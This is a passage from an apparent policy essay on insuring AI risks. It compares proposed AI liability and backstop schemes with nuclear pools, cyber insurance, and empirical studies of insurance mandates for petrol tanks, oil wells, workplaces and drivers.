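Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement of private insurers, a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, and a government backstop, but they do not say how large each layer should be. The government might also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of models, which no private inspector could carry out.

In Lawfare, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. Like the nuclear industry pool, this would give each company a reason to watch the others. A careful developer might object to paying for a reckless rival it could not control, so the proposal would work better if developers could also inspect one another.

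Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors receive a high return but bear the losses if a defined disaster happens. An earthquake bond can pay out based on the recorded magnitude, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* finds no comparable measure for AI. Trout and colleagues note that such bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance cover, and that someone still has to assess the risk before investors will buy them.

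CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop in stages, since nobody can design one well without data on losses. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. CSIS replies that, if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But developers and insurers who expect the government to pay for the worst losses may take less care to avoid them. Charging them in advance for the backstop would help.

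### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Utilities would not build reactors without a cap on their liability, so Congress could offer one in the Price-Anderson Act and require them to carry insurance in return. AI developers have already built their models without adequate insurance against catastrophes, so they have less reason to accept similar conditions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* describes a federal backstop as the most politically difficult option for now, because no AI disaster has yet forced the government to act.

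The nuclear mandate also depends on licensing. An operator without insurance cannot legally run its reactor, and the regulator knows where every reactor is. No federal statute requires a licence to train or release an AI model. An AI insurance mandate would need an agency to decide which developers it covers and stop those that do not comply. The mandate would be harder to enforce against foreign developers, or after a developer had published a model for anyone to download.

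AI developers would be easier to supervise than nuclear plants in some ways, because only a few are at the frontier and an insurer can test a model without endangering a town. But an insurer would need the developer's help to test each new model, whereas the lessons an engineer learns at one reactor may be useful at others for decades.

AI developers would also find it harder to share the cost of a disaster. A payment of $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the industry pool raises $15 billion. Five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to match that. An accident at one reactor leaves the others physically intact, but a single faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. Rival developers might also have used the same flawed methods. CSIS compares this risk to terrorism or a pandemic.

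Channelling liability to developers would simplify claims, but it could make others less careful. A business that let an AI agent control a power network without human approval might owe nothing after a disaster. Trout's proposal reduces this problem by channelling liability only for catastrophes. Trout and colleagues also point out that laws that channel liability usually still let the company that pays try to recover money from others at fault.

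The worst AI disasters would cause far more harm than any of these schemes could cover. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an AI system killing a million people. American regulators value a life at $10 million, so the harm would be $10 trillion, about 600 times what Price-Anderson's three layers could pay. An insurer with a $2 billion limit would lose the same amount whether a disaster cost $3 billion or $10 trillion, so it would gain nothing extra from preventing the larger one. Trout replies that, above a certain level of damage, higher limits would not make insurers or developers do much more about safety. That is plausible if the same safeguards prevent both disasters, but less so if the larger one would happen in a different way.

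If a catastrophe left nobody to sue, insurance could not compensate anyone, but charging developers beforehand could still affect what they do. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), also by Trout, proposes a compulsory government programme that would charge developers according to experts' estimates of the risk they create. A developer whose model had a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of causing $10 trillion of harm would pay $1 billion a year. Trout accepts that even a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe. Unlike a private insurer, the experts would not lose money if they underestimated the danger, and the fee would in effect be a tax on risk that the government sets and collects.

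## Cyber insurance and an earlier forecast of the same kind

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier predicted in *The Insurance Takeover* (February 2001) that insurance companies would eventually "subsume the computer security industry". He expected every business to insure against hacking, and insurers to charge different premiums for different brands of firewall. He thought a finance director would replace Windows with a secure version of Linux if that halved the premium, and Microsoft would lose sales. Schneier stood to gain from this, because his company sold network monitoring and had arranged insurance for its customers through Lloyd's of London.

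Twenty-five years later, only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of small and midsize firms buy such insurance, as Hinton reports in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026). Insurers collected more than $16 billion in cyber premiums worldwide in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). But they cover only about 1 per cent of the world's cyber losses, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study by staff of two international bodies of financial supervisors.

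Schneier was also wrong about products. Windows still runs most office computers, and insurers mostly set premiums by a firm's revenue and industry. A Google programme may come closest to his brand-by-brand pricing. It checks how cloud customers have set up their systems and can send the results to selected insurers. He did better on security practices. He expected insurers to ask how firms check who is logging in, and many insurers now refuse to cover firms without multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

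Schneier later wrote in *Hacking the Business Climate for Network Security* (2004) that insurers would transform computer security only after the law made software companies pay for flaws in their products. American software companies still rarely have to pay for them. The disappointing record of cyber insurance is therefore evidence against the strong version of the AI forecast, in which private rules replace statute, but it hardly tests the version in which insurers improve safety once the law makes companies liable.

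### How the market grew

Insurers began selling narrow policies for internet risks in the late 1990s, and from the start they made coverage conditional on security precautions. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006) compares three early policies, all of which excluded losses caused by a failure to take reasonable steps to maintain and upgrade security. Insurers also refused to pay firms that had not backed up their files.

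Much of the early demand for cyber insurance came from a public law. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data, and many of those people sued. Insurers offered to pay the legal bills, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). A 2015 study they cite put a breached company's average legal costs at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying people. Ordinary business policies began to exclude the cost of responding to a breach, so more firms bought separate cyber policies.

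Property insurers were slower to see the danger. In 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that first spread through Ukrainian accounting software, disabled computers around the world. Currat and colleagues report that about 85 per cent of the insured losses fell on property policies that neither explicitly covered nor excluded cyber attacks, which is known as silent cover. Two years later Lloyd's told its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered such attacks. By 2022 silent cover accounted for only about 7 per cent of the losses in a British regulator's disaster scenarios.

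In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to make the cyber insurance market grow. It expected insurers to spread good security as fire insurers had spread sprinklers. Insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, and they could change their requirements every year, while a regulation might take many years to pass.

Ransomware showed how little insurers had learned. From 2019, more criminals locked companies' data and demanded money to release it. Claims reached about two-thirds of American cyber premiums in 2020 and 2021. Insurers doubled or tripled the price for many customers and became much stricter about whom they covered. The insurance broker Marsh listed 12 safeguards, including MFA, tested backups and software that detects intruders on individual computers, and a firm that lacked any of them risked being unable to buy insurance.

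Insurers deserve only part of the credit for the spread of MFA. New York's financial regulator had already required it for many remote logins, and payment-card companies demanded it in their contracts. But insurers could put pressure on firms in almost any industry.

Since then prices have fallen. American premiums dropped 7 per cent in 2024 while the number of claims rose almost 40 per cent, according to Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally*. In 2025 the loss ratio, or claims as a share of premiums, rose from 48.7 to 53 per cent, its highest since the ransomware surge. An analyst at the ratings agency AM Best, quoted in Reinsurance News, points out that prices jumped immediately during that surge, whereas this time the price cuts are getting faster. Insurers competing this hard for customers will probably struggle to demand expensive safeguards.

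### Whether the required safeguards cut claims

The most detailed public evidence comes from Marsh's parent company, Marsh McLennan, which earns money from arranging cyber insurance. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched firms' answers to a security questionnaire with American claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each safeguard, it divided the probability of a claim or incident among firms without the safeguard by the probability among firms with it. A result above 1 means that firms with the safeguard were less likely to have a claim or incident.

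| Safeguard | Probability without it ÷ probability with it | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that keeps secure settings in place | 5.58 | 96% |
| Tool that manages administrator rights on each computer | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on individual computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Aim to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| MFA for remote logins, administrators and critical data | 1.44 | Not given |

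MFA was associated with a clear benefit only when firms used it widely. The result for requiring MFA on administrators' accounts, considered alone, was 0.85, which means firms with this requirement had slightly more claims than firms without it. An insurer that asks only whether a firm uses MFA will miss this difference.

These figures do not prove that the safeguards prevented claims. Only 4 per cent of firms did not enforce secure settings, and those firms may have neglected much else. The analysts also examined each safeguard separately, but careful firms tend to adopt several together. Even so, the top result surprised the analysts, because most insurers had been stressing MFA, intruder detection and control of administrators' accounts. Insurers were evidently demanding safeguards before they had good evidence about which mattered most.

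Marsh's 2025 study found smaller differences. For each additional 25 per cent of a firm's computers that had intruder-detection software, a breach was 10 per cent less likely, according to Reinsurance News. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13 per cent less likely to suffer a serious one, Marsh says.

By then, 90 to 100 per cent of applicants answered yes to the question about MFA, according to Marsh, so the answer no longer separated safe firms from risky ones (Hinton, *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind*, 2026). One manufacturer required MFA on every account but allowed codes sent by text message. An attacker captured the finance chief's login details, took over the account and stole £150,000. Newer methods, such as physical security keys, will not complete a login on a fake website, but only 14 per cent of organisations use them. A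 recent paper urges insurers to ask about these methods. Its authors worked with Yubico, which sells security keys, though Marsh's claims data also support the newer methods.

Attackers keep changing their methods. At Resilience, a cyber insurer, fraud that relies on deceiving people rose from 17.7 per cent of losses in the first half of 2024 to 85.3 per cent in the first half of 2026. In November, *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask* (Roxanne San Jose, 2026) described a similar problem with ransomware. A requirement can therefore work well at first but lose much of its value within a few years.

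Claims from large companies have become rarer but more expensive. Among companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, the insurer Chubb's claims fell in a year from about 15 per 100 policies to about 10, while the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. The average cost per policy therefore rose from about $330,000 to $440,000. Currat and colleagues credit better security for holding down the number of claims. That is plausible, but the figures include only insured firms, so they cannot show how many would have improved their security without an insurer's demands.

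### Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, think cyber insurance mostly helps firms cover the costs of attacks and avoid liability, and does little to prevent attacks. They expect AI insurance to do the same.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff start with the shortage of data. The law made companies report thefts of personal data but not most other attacks, and victims had good reasons to keep quiet. Insurers built up their own records over time, but attackers changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks until 2022.

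Insurers also struggle to judge how secure each customer is. Most rely on long questionnaires, which can show that a firm uses encryption and multi-factor authentication, but not that the encryption is badly done or that some old accounts lack multi-factor authentication. They therefore base most premiums on revenue and industry, so a hospital that spends an extra $500,000 a year on security may pay the same as one that does not.

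An insurer could send experts to inspect each network, but brokers and customers prefer a quick application, so a stricter insurer may lose business to a rival. Inspection is also expensive compared with the typical risk. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) uses a median loss of $170,000 and a 1.5 per cent yearly chance of a loss for information companies, which implies an expected loss of $2,550 a year. The true average is higher because a few losses are enormous, but a $20,000 inspection would still be hard to justify for a small customer.

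The study therefore considers inspecting firms only after an attack, to catch those that lied to get a discount. If 1.5 per cent of customers are attacked each year, a $20,000 inspection after each attack costs an average of $300 per customer. This is affordable, but it improves security only if firms expect to be caught. It would do little about a firm that mistakenly believes its MFA covers every account.

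The lawyers insurers supply after an attack make the shortage of data worse. They sometimes keep any mention of missing safeguards out of the written record, so even an insurer with thousands of claims may not know which safeguards would have helped.

The shortage has begun to ease. Hinton's *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (2026) reports that insurers pooled 69,683 claims for a 2026 study by Verizon researchers. Cost data helps insurers set prices, but to learn what prevents attacks they also need to know which safeguards each victim had.

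Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require AI companies to report incidents and to test and audit their systems, instead of waiting for insurers to collect the evidence. They admit that regulators will also find it hard to choose the right safeguards. Their argument therefore supports mandatory reporting more strongly than detailed government safety rules.

### Trout's reply

Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, replies first that cyber insurers have priced the risk well overall. They typically aim for a loss ratio (losses as a share of premiums) of 40 to 60 per cent. In 2017 the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks caused about $3.06 billion of insured losses, yet the American industry's loss ratio was only 32.4 per cent, lower than in earlier years. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers worldwide and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5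 billion, but early reports showed no large rise in premiums. Trout attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the sudden shift to working from home during the pandemic.

The 2017 cyber loss ratio of 32.4 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 85 per cent of NotPetya's insured losses fell on property policies and so mostly did not count towards it. Trout also treats a ratio below 40 per cent as a possible sign of overpricing, so the figure may mean that customers were paying too much. The pandemic can't fully explain the later losses, because Marsh found that ransomware attacks began to rise in 2019.

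Trout is still right that the industry recovered. Shostack + Friends Blog's *AI Insurance Won't Save You* says insurers have consistently mispriced cyber risk because they know little about what causes serious attacks. But the 2025 loss ratio of 53 per cent is within the normal range, although it is rising. Insurers achieved this partly by limiting and excluding catastrophic losses.

But Schwarcz and Wolff accept that pricing by a firm's revenue and industry may work well enough to keep cyber insurers solvent. They object that it doesn't reward a firm for being careful. Trout concedes that good overall pricing is little evidence that insurers charge each customer the right amount.

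The second part of the reply, that insurers can require a safeguard even when they cannot price it, is more convincing. Cyber insurers have agreed on MFA and intruder detection as basic requirements, which Trout takes as proof that they can find safeguards of lasting value. But text-message codes, one form of MFA, are weak, which suggests that even these requirements need regular revision.

Trout adds that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. This partly answers the complaint about poor checks, though a scan from outside can find an exposed server but may not show whether everyone in the finance department uses a security key. Scanning also does not guarantee low losses. At-Bay, an insurer known for monitoring its customers' security, had a loss ratio of 73 per cent in 2025, compared with 53 per cent for the industry. That is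 only one year's result, and it depends on At-Bay's prices as well as its customers' security.

Finally, Trout argues that even crude premiums restrain risky activity. This is true in principle, but the effect may be tiny. If a firm with $100 million of revenue pays $50,000 for cyber cover and its premium rises in proportion to revenue, another $10 million of sales adds only $5,000 to the premium. Revenue is also a poor measure of some AI risks. A company that lets an AI agent make payments without human approval has taken on much more risk, even if its sales stay the same.

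Trout offers no market solution to the problem of lawyers who hide what went wrong, and agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that the law has to require more disclosure.

### What carries over to AI

AI insurers face the same shortage of data, since companies can keep most AI failures private. Cyber insurers also face correlated losses, because three companies provide more than 60 per cent of the world's cloud computing, and each had a serious outage in 2025. Insurers have again begun to move from silent cover to exclusions, this time for AI. According to CSIS, American state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses.

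Insurers know less about good safeguards for AI than they knew about computer security in 2019. Security experts had recommended MFA for years before insurers insisted on it, whereas AI experts agree on little beyond general ideas such as testing and audits. A cyber insurer also sees most of its claims under one kind of policy, but AI losses are spread across many, so an insurer may find it harder to build up AI expertise in one team.

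AI may be easier to insure in other ways. Most cyber losses come from criminals, but many AI losses are accidents. An insurer's rule requiring backups could stay useful for longer with AI, because an agent that deletes the wrong records isn't trying to get around the rule. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that AI changes too quickly for old data to be reliable, except in narrow uses with a long record. They do expect insurers to handle self-driving car crashes well, because these are frequent and hard to hide.

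Shared models could also make inspection cheaper. Every company's network is different, so a cyber insurer learns little about one customer by inspecting another. But thousands of businesses use the same few AI models, so an insurer could use one set of tests for all those businesses, although it would still have to check how each had set up its agent.

The most important difference may be who suffers the loss. Ransomware stops the insured company's own business, and Currat and colleagues cite figures from the reinsurer Munich Re in which such interruptions make up 51 per cent of the cost. The company so has its own reasons to accept an insurer's advice, as the New England mill owners did, whereas an AI developer's liability insurance would mostly pay for harm to other people. Cyber insurers had the easier task in this respect, but they still needed two decades and a wave of ransomware to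 agree on a basic list of safeguards.

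## Statistical studies of liability and insurance requirements

When one state changes its insurance rules and its neighbour does not, economists can compare accidents in the two states. This can give a better comparison than cyber insurers' claims data, which cannot show how customers would have behaved without insurance. Economists have used such changes to study petrol tanks, oil wells and cars, with conflicting results.

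### Petrol tanks in Michigan

In the late 1980s the US federal government began requiring owners of underground petrol tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, which can contaminate drinking water. Owners could buy private insurance or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund, paid for mainly by fuel taxes. Such funds typically charged an owner about $100 a year per tank, however old or rusty the tank was. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

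*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks before and after the switch, using records of about 236,000 tanks. Michigan's yearly rate fell from 6.51 leaks per 100 sites in 1990–94 to 2.56 in 1996–2003, while Illinois's fell from 5.23 to 2.82. Leaks would have fallen anyway, because federal standards required owners to protect, replace or close old steel tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's (23 per cent of Michigan's starting rate). With about 26,000 sites, that is 400 fewer leaks a year. At $125,000 a clean-up, Michigan saved about $400 million over eight years.

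Private insurers' prices probably explain much of the difference. One insurer's basic premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost only about $3,000 more and saved over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. A past leak raised the premium by 10 to 20 per cent, and some insurers refused to cover the oldest steel tanks. By 2003 about the same share of sites had closed in Michigan as in Illinois, but Michigan's owners seem to have closed or replaced their worst tanks sooner.

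Only one state, Michigan, made the switch, so the size of the effect is less certain than one might expect from the number of tanks. Michigan also started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. Owners who knew that the state fund was about to close had a reason to report old leaks while it would still pay, which would exaggerate the later fall in reported leaks. Yin and colleagues left out 1995, but that may not remove the problem, because the legislature had already voted in 1994 to close the fund.

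A more important limit is that the study compares two kinds of insurance. It shows that owners took more care when their premiums depended on risk than when everyone paid the same, but not that they took more care than they would have without insurance. It is therefore not direct evidence of what Trout calls a net regulatory effect.

Government also did much of the regulating. Federal rules required the insurance, set technical standards and set fines of $11,000 a day for owners who hid a leak, while Michigan's inspectors checked 30 to 40 per cent of tanks a year. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) explains why compulsory insurance might still help. Small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt. Regulators also cannot check every firm's safety measures, but they can more easily check that each firm has a valid policy.

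An AI insurer would struggle to set premiums the way tank insurers did. A tank's age and material are easy to verify, and engineers knew how each affected the chance of a leak. Nobody has comparable figures for how an AI model's features affect the chance of harm.

### Oil and gas wells in Texas

A 2001 Texas law allowed a more direct test of the judgment-proof problem. It required all oil and gas producers to post a bond, a promise by an insurer or bank to pay the state if the producer failed to plug its wells or clean up its pollution. Issuers charged more to producers with weak finances or poor safety records. After paying the state, an issuer could usually demand the money back from the producer, so a bond creates less moral hazard than ordinary insurance.

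About three-fifths of producers had yearly revenue of less than roughly $250,000, so they could easily go bankrupt and leave the state to deal with their wells. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the law greatly improved small producers' environmental record and cut their output. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

Each producer had to post its bond when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. In that year 28 per cent of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry, up from 16.5 per cent the year before, while the figure for the largest fifth stayed at about 7 per cent. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare producers that already had bonds with similar ones that did not yet need them. Output fell by about 5 per cent among the smaller four-fifths of firms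 once the rule applied to them. Renewals in other years had no measurable effect.

Firms leaving the industry had been abandoning about 16 unplugged wells, known as orphan wells, each month, but afterwards they abandoned about three. Orphan wells fell by 65 per cent relative to the number of sites the departing firms had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25 per cent. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69 per cent, or 51 per cent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

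The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the evidence on orphan wells. Only statewide totals are available, so we can't tell whether small producers were responsible for the fall in blowouts. Boomhower also measures the fall from June 2001, when the law passed, but no producer had to post a bond under it until March 2002. Some producers may have improved early to get a cheaper bond, but something other than the law could also have reduced blowouts.

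Some of the improvement came from bad firms leaving the market rather than reforming. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the producers with the worst environmental records left. An insurance mandate for businesses that deploy AI might similarly remove careless firms, which would be useful, but a small, careful firm might also struggle to find an insurer willing to assess it at a reasonable price.

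The law did not solve the problem permanently, and Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). One reason is that the bonds are small. Under the 2001 law, a producer with up to ten wells could post a $25,000 bond, but plugging a single well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000.

Another reason is that a large company can sell an ageing well to a small one that will never be able to plug it. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Idle wells that had changed owners were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged within five years than those that had not. The gap was wider for wells sold to small firms. Armitage recommends adequate bonds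 from the start of a well's life, according to Resources' *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans?*.

Companies have used small firms to avoid liability. In 1990 Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. An AI company could similarly leave its riskiest applications to a thinly funded subsidiary or start-up. An insurance mandate that covered only the largest developers would encourage this unless it also covered whoever took over the risk.

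### Workplace deaths

Almost all American states require employers to insure against workers' compensation claims, which do not depend on fault. A large employer's premium depends heavily on its own record of injuries. Viscusi (1989), working with Michael Moore, combined a 1982 household survey with government records of job deaths to see how death rates varied with the benefits that employers' insurance had to pay. They estimated that job deaths would be more than 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation.

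This estimate is closer than the Michigan study to a comparison with no insurance, but it required a bold extrapolation. Every state already had workers' compensation in 1982, so Moore and Viscusi could observe only more and less generous versions of it. The estimate also combines the effect of making employers liable with the effect of insuring them. It therefore supports combining strict liability with insurance priced by risk, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from insurers.

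Employers can also lower their premiums without making work safer. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) found that when changes in the law raised the cost of insurance, employers paid workers more for dangerous tasks outside their official duties. They take this as evidence that firms widely describe dangerous jobs as safer ones to get cheaper insurance. A business could do the same by telling its insurer that an AI agent only drafts payments, even though it also sends them.

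### Drivers who agreed to monitoring

Insurers can check such claims if they can watch what a customer does. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied an American car insurer that invited new customers to plug a tracking device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, speeding and hard braking, and safe drivers earned a discount when they renewed. The records covered more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

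Drivers who completed the monitoring programme had 23 per cent fewer claims while monitored than afterwards, relative to the change among unmonitored drivers. Few had the monitoring device for the full six months, and adjusting for this raises the figure to about 30 per cent. The drivers became riskier again once the device was removed. For AI, this is an argument for monitoring agents continuously rather than testing them once a year, since a firm may behave better while an auditor is watching.

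The programme also helped the insurer identify riskier drivers. A monitoring score one standard deviation worse than average predicted 29 per cent more claims in the six months after monitoring ended. An insurer with access to an AI agent's logs might likewise identify careless customers long before they made a claim.

However, only 10 to 20 per cent of new customers completed the programme, and Jin and Vasserman think the effect on an average driver would probably be smaller. Drivers who refused may have been less able or willing to change. The study also compares insured drivers with and without monitoring, so it shows that an insurer can reduce moral hazard, but not that insured drivers are safer than uninsured ones.

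Jin and Vasserman also used an economic model to predict what would happen if the insurer had to share its data with rivals. They found that the insurer would offer smaller rewards for monitoring, fewer drivers would agree to it, and customers would be worse off. This fits Abraham and Schwarcz's concern that insurers will not pay for safety information that competitors can use for free. It also complicates proposals to make AI insurers pool their records, because pooling could give them less reason to collect the data.

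### Where insurance may have raised harm

Compulsory car insurance is a less encouraging example. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, a period in which most states made insurance compulsory. People who choose to insure may differ from those who do not, so Cohen and Dehejia looked at the extra insurance people bought because of the new laws. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13 per cent. Each one-point fall in that share led to about 2 per cent more road deaths.

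Together these estimates imply that a typical law raised deaths by about 5 per cent. Yet when Cohen and Dehejia looked for that effect directly, they called the results "somewhat equivocal". Their main comparison showed a fall in deaths and a narrower one showed a rise, and either could have been due to chance. They suggest that newly insured drivers took less care, while those who stayed uninsured took more because they were now breaking the law. That is possible, but the 2 per cent figure is too uncertain to rely on much by itself. *On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, gives the figure some support, because states that raised the minimum amount of cover tended to have higher death rates afterwards.

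Careless drivers also risk their own lives, which should limit moral hazard. An insurer that failed to supervise an AI developer could therefore do more damage than a car insurer that failed to supervise drivers.

Cohen and Dehejia found a clearer effect from no-fault laws, under which injured drivers claim from their own insurers and can sue each other only in more serious cases. These laws raised traffic deaths by about 6 per cent, which would mean 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year if every state had them. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether no-fault laws raised deaths, lowered them or had no effect. Cohen and Dehejia argue that some had confused the effect of limiting lawsuits with that of compulsory insurance, because many states introduced both at once. If they are right, the threat of a lawsuit makes people more careful even when an insurer would pay most of the damages.

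Companies can respond to insurance in the same way. The Chinese government has pressed heavily polluting firms to insure against pollution claims, and in 2022 Chen and colleagues reported that firms' environmental performance worsened after they bought the insurance. Firms that expected trouble may have been more likely to buy it, so cause and effect are harder to separate here than in Michigan, where every tank owner had to switch.

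Moral hazard may be weaker for rare disasters. In a laboratory experiment published in 2020, Jantsje Mol and colleagues let people pay for protection against an imaginary flood. Insurance led them to spend less on protection when the chance of a flood was 15 per cent, but not when it was 3 per cent. This is mildly reassuring for insurance against AI catastrophes, but the players knew the exact odds and were protecting their own imaginary homes. An AI developer can only guess at the odds and would be insuring against harm to other people.

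### Whether product liability makes products safer

All these insurers had a risk to price because the law made someone pay for accidents. Whether that legal duty makes products safer is also disputed. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that it adds little for many widely sold products, because a manufacturer with a dangerous product already risks losing customers and breaking safety regulations. They found no good evidence in research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that lawsuits had improved safety. They also estimated that for every dollar a victim receives, legal and administrative costs come to about another dollar.

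John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year that Polinsky and Shavell had concluded too much from a few studies and had undervalued other benefits of product liability, such as an injured person's right to hold a manufacturer to account. Their reply mainly shows that the effect of liability on safety is an open question. That effect is hard to measure because the threat of liability covers every manufacturer at once, which leaves no similar group without it for comparison.

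Polinsky and Shavell's argument is also weaker for AI than for cars. They accept that liability is more useful where customers and regulators do little to keep a product safe. Few public rules cover the design of AI agents, and a customer can't easily tell a reliable one from a dangerous one. Trout's review of the theory finds that liability usually helps when customers can't see how safe a product is, but has mixed effects when firms can prove its safety in other ways, such as through independent tests. If good private certification became common, lawsuits might do less to improve safety.

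A 1993 study of American manufacturers by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore used the cost of liability insurance to measure the threat of lawsuits. Low and moderate costs were associated with more research and more new products, while very high costs were associated with less research and fewer new products. At the average level, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15 per cent. This suggests that moderate liability need not stifle a young industry, despite some developers' worry that liability would slow innovation. However, new products are not always safer.

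In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers of small planes once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok reported in 2012 that a plane's chance of an accident fell by more than a tenth after it passed that age. They also found signs that owners and pilots became more careful once they could no longer expect to win damages from the manufacturer.

The study provides little evidence on whether liability leads to better designs, because a manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago. For AI, it suggests that deployers might likewise take less care if the law placed all liability on the developer. Unlike the maker of an old plane, a developer can still change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, so ending its liability after a few years would remove a useful incentive to do so.

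### Why the results differ

The table sets out what changed in each setting.

| Setting | Rule or change | Harm | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol tanks, Michigan | Private insurance replaced a state fund with flat fees | Fell | 23% of the starting leak rate |
| Oil and gas wells, Texas | Compulsory bonds | Fell | Orphan wells down 65%, water violations down 25% |
| American workplaces | Employer liability without fault, with insurance | Fell | Deaths over 20% higher without it |
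| Drivers in 22 states | Voluntary monitoring by an insurer | Fell | About 30% fewer claims while monitored |
| Cars, American states | Compulsory insurance | Unclear | 2% more deaths per point fall in uninsured drivers, but no clear direct effect |
| Cars, American states | No-fault limits on lawsuits | Rose | About 6% more deaths |
| Polluting firms, China | Pollution insurance | Rose | Worse environmental performance |
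| Small aircraft | End of manufacturers' liability after 18 years | Fell | Accidents down by more than a tenth |

Insurance worked best where insurers could see how risky each customer was and charge accordingly. It also helped where small firms would otherwise have left others to pay for the harm they caused. Where cover mainly protected people from the cost of their own carelessness, harm stayed about the same or rose. These results fit the theory of moral hazard fairly well, but researchers chose these settings partly because they had good records, which also help insurers judge risk.

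The compulsory schemes that reduced harm all began with legislation. Congress made tank owners prove they could pay, Texas made producers post bonds, and states made employers liable. Private firms then set the prices and sometimes decided who could stay in business. This is good evidence for the conditional version of the forecast, but it is not evidence that private rules can replace statute.

None of these studies concerns a fast-changing technology with few past losses. Before the switch, Michigan had well over 1,000 leaks a year, and steel rusted much the same way from decade to decade. Businesses that deploy AI agents may come to resemble the tank owners, since there are many of them, they often make mistakes, and some could not pay for a large one. Frontier developers are too few for this kind of statistical comparison, and they have not yet caused the catastrophe an insurance mandate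 would be meant to prevent.

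## What insurers are doing about AI

Many American insurers have asked for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, because an insurer may not know which model a customer uses, or even that it uses one. Michigan's insurers, by contrast, could base premiums on a petrol tank's age and wall material. A few companies do sell policies that expressly cover AI.

### The new exclusions

Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as libel. Insurers usually build these policies from standard wording supplied by the data company Verisk. In January 2026 Verisk introduced three optional clauses that exclude generative AI, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out:

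- Form CG 40 47 excludes injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes libel.
- Form CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- Form CG 35 08 excludes injury and property damage from the cover for a firm's products and finished work.

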